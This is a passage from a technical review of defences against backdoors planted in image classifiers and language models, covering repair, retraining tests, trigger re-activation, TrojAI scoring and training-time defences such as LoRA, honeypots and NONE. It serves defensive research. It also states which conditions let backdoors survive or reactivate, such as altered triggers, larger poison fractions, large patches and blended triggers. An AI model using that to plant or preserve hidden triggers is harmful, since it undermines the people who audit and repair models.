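If the repaired network reaches 80% and the control reaches 4%, the repair has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Researchers who planted the backdoor can easily make this comparison because they know the trigger. A defender with a suspicious network from elsewhere has to reconstruct the trigger, and if the reconstruction is poor, a negative result is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

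Redundancy may be one reason the backdoor returns so quickly. Suppose the network changes its answer when the trigger signal exceeds 10, and that one channel contributes 9 and another 6. If a defender prunes the first channel, the signal drops to 6 and the attack fails. Retraining then only has to increase the second channel's contribution by a little more than 4, whereas a clean network would have to learn the whole signal.

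A backdoor with only one path can also return if the defence cut that path at a single point. The layers before the cut still detect the trigger, and retraining only has to reconnect them to the output. This would explain the result for FST, which resets the final layer. It also fits the experiment in which Xiao and colleagues disabled a backdoor by pruning one layer, although most of the backdoor's neurons were in other layers.

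Min and colleagues describe the problem in terms of distance between weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × *W*(backdoored) + *t* × *W*(repaired)

At *t* = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and at *t* = 0 it is the backdoored one. For most defences, the attack success rate climbed above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. The exception was a repair in which Min and colleagues fine-tuned the network on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger. Its attack success rate stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored share exceeded 80%.

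That repair also held up in the retraining test. In ResNet-18 with 5% poisoned data, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after retraining. The backdoor could still have been present, because training on correctly labelled triggered images also teaches the network to resist the trigger, and a strong opposing response could be enough to pass the test.

Defenders usually don't have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues developed a method that uses a reconstructed one. At each step, it calculates the update from weights slightly closer to the backdoored network, which drives the repaired network further from the backdoored one. On the same ResNet-18 networks, the attack success rate was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 1.6% after repair to 7.5% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5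 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Altered triggers and clean controls

An attacker who can't retrain the repaired network might change the trigger instead. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first measured how much of a backdoor remains inside a network. They selected the neurons that responded most to the trigger and compared their activations in the backdoored, repaired and clean networks. For each layer, they calculated

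(*S*(repaired) − *S*(clean)) / (1 − *S*(clean))

where *S* is the similarity to the backdoored network's activations, from 0 to 1. They then averaged the result over the layers. If the repaired network has a similarity of 0.9 and the clean one 0.4, the result is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. A clean network scores 0 and an unrepaired one 1.

Many repaired networks scored high even though their attack success rates were near zero. FST scored especially high, which is further evidence that it disconnects the backdoor at the end of the network and leaves the earlier layers mostly unchanged. FT-SAM and I-BAU scored lower.

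Zhu and colleagues then searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after FT-SAM was 4.4% with the original trigger and 96.0% with an altered one. After FST, the rates were 2.4% and 96.5%.

The same kind of search also works on networks that never had a backdoor, so these figures alone don't prove that the backdoors were still there. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks and 93.9% on repaired ones, so most of the effect there could come from ordinary adversarial alterations. The evidence is better on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 39.8% and 71.0%. Across four set-ups, the averages were 61.7% and 79.3%, so the repaired networks were more vulnerable, but by much less than the comparison with the original trigger suggests.

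Min and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for image alterations that would reactivate a backdoor. The alterations they first found also fooled clean networks. They then penalised alterations that misled the network repaired with the real trigger. The new alterations had little effect on clean networks but still raised the attack success rate of repaired networks by 66 percentage points on average, which is more convincing evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

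### Measuring removal in language models

TrojAI also ran a mitigation round for language models, in which teams received models and returned repaired versions. The programme scored the results by fidelity:

fidelity = ((*A* before − *A* after) / *A* before) × (*M* after / *M* before)

*A* is the attack success rate, and *M* is the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the first section. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 18% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%. The first factor is (90 − 18)/90 = 0.8 and the second is 54/60 = 0.9, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A repair that removed the backdoor completely without lowering the MMLU score would have a fidelity of 1.

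The best of seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, but its average attack success rate after mitigation was still 66%. For a model with that rate, the formula gives at most 0.34 unless the MMLU score rises, so the leaderboard apparently calculates the two averages differently. An entry labelled as an example came third, with 0.45.

The entry with the lowest remaining attack success rate, 40.5%, had an average MMLU score of 25%. Guessing would achieve the same score on an exam with four options per question, so the repair had destroyed the model's ability to do the exam. Such damage lowers fidelity less than one might expect. A repair that cut the attack success rate to zero but lowered the MMLU score from 60% to 25% would have a fidelity of 1 × 25/60 = 0.42, about the same as the fifth-placed entry.

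Pruning has also had modest results on smaller language tasks. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested pruning against an attack that uses sentence structure as the trigger, on a model that classifies film reviews. The attack still succeeded 41.7% of the time after fine-tuning alone, and between 31.7% and 37.5% of the time with five pruning methods. Clean accuracy with those methods was between 91.6% and 92.7%. Rewriting a review with a different structure can mislead a clean model too, so some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor.

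### When the backdoor shares its parts

The more precise methods from earlier sections can disable or at least weaken a backdoor. These include removing isolated components, resetting features and subtracting a direction from the activations.

However, Antoun and colleagues chose their features by running the model on the real triggers, and Zeng and colleagues needed a clean fine-tuned model for comparison. A defender with an unfamiliar model may have neither the triggers nor a clean model. Unlearning a backdoor through further training can require similar knowledge. Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to train against.

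A defender who knows the trigger still has to decide which stage of the backdoor to cut. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French trigger shares five of its top ten attention heads with ordinary French. Removing all ten would therefore remove half of the top French heads, but keeping the shared five would leave half of the trigger's top heads in place. Removing shared heads made the models worse at German, but the two larger models may have had other ways of producing French.

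If the model can produce French without the shared heads, the trigger may still be able to make it do so after a defender cuts them. Cutting the recognition of the Latin phrase should do less harm, since the model has little need for it when processing ordinary text, but that recognition is spread over many early heads.

The retraining check could help choose between these options. If a repair removes recognition of the phrase, the model should relearn the backdoor about as slowly as a clean model does, but it should relearn quickly if the repair removes only the link between the phrase and the French output. Min and colleagues tested image classifiers and left language models to future work.

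A test of the damage would also have to cover the abilities that share components with the backdoor. MMLU is an English exam, so a repair that removed a model's ability to use French could still have a fidelity close to 1.

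## Can limiting capacity during training keep a backdoor out?

Repairing a backdoored network is unreliable, so some researchers try to stop the backdoor from forming while the network trains on poisoned data. If spare capacity lets a network learn a backdoor, limiting capacity during training should help, but only if the limit hinders learning the backdoor before it hinders learning the normal task.

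### Learning the main task, then stopping

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning on poisoned data has two stages. The model first learns the patterns that most examples share, which belong to the main task, and only later learns the rarer link between the trigger and the target label. A defender could therefore limit training to the first stage. Zhu and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-base, a BERT-like language model, by reducing the number of passes through the data, the learning rate or the trainable capacity.

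To reduce capacity, they froze the model's own weights and trained only a small adapter. They generated all of the adapter's parameters from a short list of numbers, the bottleneck. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

*v* = *Wh*

where *v* contains the adapter's parameters, *h* the 1 to 256 numbers in the bottleneck, and *W* the weights that convert one into the other. With a rare word as the trigger in film reviews, shrinking the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 lowered the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

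This probably doesn't reduce capacity, because training also adjusts *W*. With a bottleneck of one number, *W* still has one weight for each adapter parameter, so *v* can take any value as long as *h* isn't zero. The adapter can represent the same functions as before, but its parameters change more slowly during training. If every number in *h* is 1 and a training step changes each weight in *W* by 0.001, an adapter parameter can change by 0.256 with a bottleneck of 256, but by only 0.001 with a bottleneck of one.

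Slower learning would also explain why the other two methods have similar effects. With an inserted sentence as the trigger, the attack success rate was 99.9% after ten passes through the data and 35.2% after one, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. A bottleneck of one gave an attack success rate of 42.2% and clean accuracy of 92.8%. But Zhu and colleagues found the bottleneck somewhat more useful than the other methods, so slower learning may not be the whole explanation.

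The defence relies on the trigger being rare, and it weakened as the poison fraction rose. With a bottleneck of one, the rare-word trigger's success rate increased from 10.2% to 14.5% as the poison fraction rose from 2.5% to 12.5%. The success rate of a trigger based on sentence structure increased from 42.1% to 65.9% as the poison fraction rose from 10% to 20%.

Limiting capacity suppresses whatever is uncommon in the training data, including legitimate tasks. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles and trained a model to classify both. Reducing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on the reviews and 24.2 on the news articles.

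### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA, the most common kind of low-rank adapter, restricts fine-tuning more directly. It leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds an update

Δ*W* = *BA*

where *A* has *r* rows and *B* has *r* columns. The number *r* is the rank. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, full fine-tuning adjusts about 1.05 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 16,384, or 1.6% as many.

Zhu and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA did not protect their models well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found LoRA more protective in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* They fine-tuned BERT-large on six two-class language tasks, with a short string of punctuation as the trigger. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on some tasks, by up to 30%, but the two were about equal on another. Across ranks from 4 to 512, a higher rank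 made the model more vulnerable.

Rank had the opposite effect when Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random without adding a trigger. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and on film reviews the loss was large for ranks below 16. Lowering the rank to keep out backdoors may therefore make the model more sensitive to ordinary labelling errors.

The explanation uses the neural tangent kernel. At the start of training, a LoRA update responds to a layer's input only through the *r* directions in *A*. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and the rank is 8, the update does not respond to the other 1,016 directions, which leaves fewer ways to separate triggered examples from clean ones. The theory also predicts that smaller starting values in *A* improve resistance to backdoors, and the experimental results matched this prediction. But the kernel describes a network whose features stay fixed,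 whereas *A* changes during real training.

The benefit is unlikely to come from a lack of storage. At 2 bits per parameter, the 16,384 adjustable weights for a single matrix could store a simple 160-bit backdoor rule about 200 times.

Learning speed could again matter more than capacity. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 for low-rank LoRA and a tenth of that for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so their comparisons change the learning rate along with the rank. Tracking the attack success rate until it levelled off would show whether low-rank models never learn the backdoor or just learn it later.

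*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines the related problem of removing an existing backdoor by fine-tuning. Under DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the attack success rate stayed close to its maximum. RoRA, a regularised version of LoRA, usually reduced it to single digits or slightly above, and worked over a broad range of ranks. However, increasing RoRA's scaling factor, which controls the size of the update, to 128 raised the rate to 69.2%. Rank is thus only one of the settings that matter, and low-rank training doesn't reliably remove an existing backdoor.

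### Giving the backdoor somewhere to go

Two other defences let part of the network learn the backdoor and then discard that part. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) divides an image classifier into a large stem and a small classification head, made up of the last few layers. During training on the poisoned data, the stem is also trained so that a second head can reconstruct the original image from its output. This is meant to make the stem represent the image's actual content, so that the classification head learns the shortcut from trigger to target label. The defender then resets the classification head and retrains it on a small set of clean images, without changing the stem.

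With 10% of the training data poisoned, this lowered the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.0% to 4.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. The reconstruction task was essential. Without it, one nearly invisible trigger still worked 99.99% of the time after the head was replaced, compared with 0.7% when the task was included.

The size of the head also mattered. The normal head had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. When the head was only the fully connected layer, four attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time after the head was replaced. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a small head can't hold the whole backdoor. A single layer can only add up the features it receives, so training probably has to form a useful trigger feature in the stem. In that case, the number of layers matters more than the number of weights. A five-layer head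 also trapped the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to between 74% and 77% because there were too few clean images to retrain it.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, put the trap near the input of a language model instead. They first froze RoBERTa-base and trained small classifiers on the outputs of different layers, using film reviews, 5% of them poisoned. Classifiers on layers 0 to 4 quickly learned to label the poisoned reviews but did poorly on clean ones. Their explanation is that the lower layers already represent words, phrases and style, which are enough to recognise a trigger, while judging a review requires its meaning, available only in higher layers.

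Their defence attaches an extra classifier, the honeypot, to layer 1. Its training gives more weight to examples it already labels confidently, by multiplying each example's gradient by the square root of the probability it gives the correct label. A probability of 0.81 gives a factor of 0.9, and a probability of 0.04 gives 0.2. The main model then largely ignores examples for which

honeypot's loss / main model's recent average loss < 0.1

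Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.5. An example with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a honeypot-to-average loss ratio of 0.04 and counts as suspicious. An example with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2, so the main model learns from it. After training, the defender removes the honeypot.

Tang and colleagues compared this with moderate-fitting on film reviews. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

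| Trigger | No defence | Moderate-fitting | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 | 52.2 | 7.7 |
| Biblical style | 100 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Sentence structure | 100 | 59.1 | 22.9 |

Extra capacity in the main model evidently doesn't stop the honeypot defence from working. In all six comparisons between the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the average attack success rate was slightly lower in the large version.

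The two traps are at opposite ends of the network, but this doesn't mean that backdoors form at opposite ends in image and language models. The stem in *Trap and Replace* has to retain information about a sticker to reconstruct an image that contains one, and the defence mainly removes the link between that information and the target label. The honeypot protects the main model by identifying suspicious examples, not by using up the model's spare capacity.

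### The hyperplane finding

A patch trigger sets certain pixels to the same values in every image. In a three-pixel image, a trigger that sets the third pixel to 1 moves every possible image onto the plane where the third value is 1. The network has to give the target label everywhere on that plane. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) prove that a backdoor that always works and has no other trigger corresponds to exactly one such region, which they call a hyperplane.

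A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels fixes 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so its region has 3,045 dimensions. Strictly speaking, that isn't a hyperplane, which would have 3,071. The theorem follows closely from the definition of a patch trigger and doesn't show which neurons the network uses. It doesn't apply to a faint pattern blended over the whole image, because such a pattern doesn't fix any pixel.

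The evidence about neurons comes from an experiment on a ResNet-18 whose backdoor was confined to known neurons. With the trigger present, the inputs to these neurons' activation functions were nearly all positive. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the neurons behaved as linear functions, which makes flat decision regions easier to form. The neurons did not show this pattern without the trigger, and neither did those of a clean network.

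The resulting method, NONE, repeats these steps during training:

1. Train the network and record every neuron's activations on the training data.
2. Flag neurons that behave almost linearly.
3. Remove training examples that produce unusual activations in the flagged neurons.
4. Reset those neurons to new starting values and continue training.

Across a range of attacks and networks, NONE lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rate was at most 2.5% for poison fractions from 0.5% to 20%. But the method failed against large triggers. A 15×15-pixel patch still worked 32% of the time, and a 20×20-pixel patch, which covers 39% of the image, worked 99.8% of the time.

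It is hard to tell how much resetting the neurons contributes, because step 3 also filters out poisoned examples. In the tests that measured this filtering, it found at least 99% of the poisoned examples and removed very few clean ones, so the network then trained on almost clean data. Natural triggers offer a partial check because networks learn them from clean data, which has no poisoned examples to remove. NONE lowered their average success rate only from 71% to 41%. This suggests that filtering accounts for much of the effect on planted backdoors, although natural triggers may also be harder to suppress for other reasons.

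### Which task does a restricted network lose first?

If a trigger is an ordinary strong feature, as Khaddaj and colleagues see it, limiting a network's capacity could backfire. A low-capacity network might learn the backdoor but fail at the normal task if the trigger is easier to recognise than the objects in the images. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their pruned networks, where clean accuracy failed before the backdoor did.

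Differentially private training, which *Training with More Confidence* uses for comparison, restricts learning rather than network size by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and adding random noise. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned, it reduced clean accuracy from 94.1% to 52.3%, but the attack success rate remained at 99.99%. This may be partly because the 2,500 poisoned images all push the network towards the same simple rule, so limiting each image's influence makes little difference.

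By contrast, when the target label depended on the image's original class, the attack success rate dropped from 92.0% to 12.2%. Clean accuracy again fell to about 52%. This backdoor requires the network to recognise the original class first, so damage to the normal task also damages the backdoor. On handwritten digits, where the normal task is easy, the same training stopped even the simpler backdoor and left clean accuracy at 97.3%.

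The classifiers that Tang and colleagues trained on RoBERTa's lower layers also learned the backdoor first, at a poison fraction of 5%. At the same fraction, with a similar trigger and the same kind of film reviews, moderate-fitting mostly kept the backdoor out. The difference is probably due to the features available to the part being trained. A classifier on layer 1 can detect the trigger word but can't easily classify the review. An adapter inside the complete pre-trained model can use features that already solve most of the task, so it needs to make only small changes to learn the rest.

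Pre-training may have a similar effect on images. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 pre-trained on ImageNet. At a low learning rate, it learned to classify CIFAR-10 images before it learned a patch trigger. They contrast this with an earlier finding that, without pre-training, the loss on poisoned examples falls first. The order also depended on the trigger. Neither a lower learning rate nor fewer passes through the data stopped the network from learning a pattern blended over the whole image.

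But weaker networks don't always learn the backdoor first. A defence called anti-backdoor learning assumes that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of a patch trigger to 1.7% in ResNet-18, but left it at 100% in VGG-16 and in an older architecture called Network in Network. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that the last two are less able to learn, and so don't learn the trigger quickly enough for the defence to identify the poisoned examples.

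None of these experiments varied only the size of a network. Training one architecture at several widths would show whether the main task or the backdoor fails first as the network shrinks. The test would have to include poison fractions well below the 0.5% to 20% typical of these defences, because a trigger that is easy to learn at 5% might be learned after the main task if it appears in only a handful of examples.
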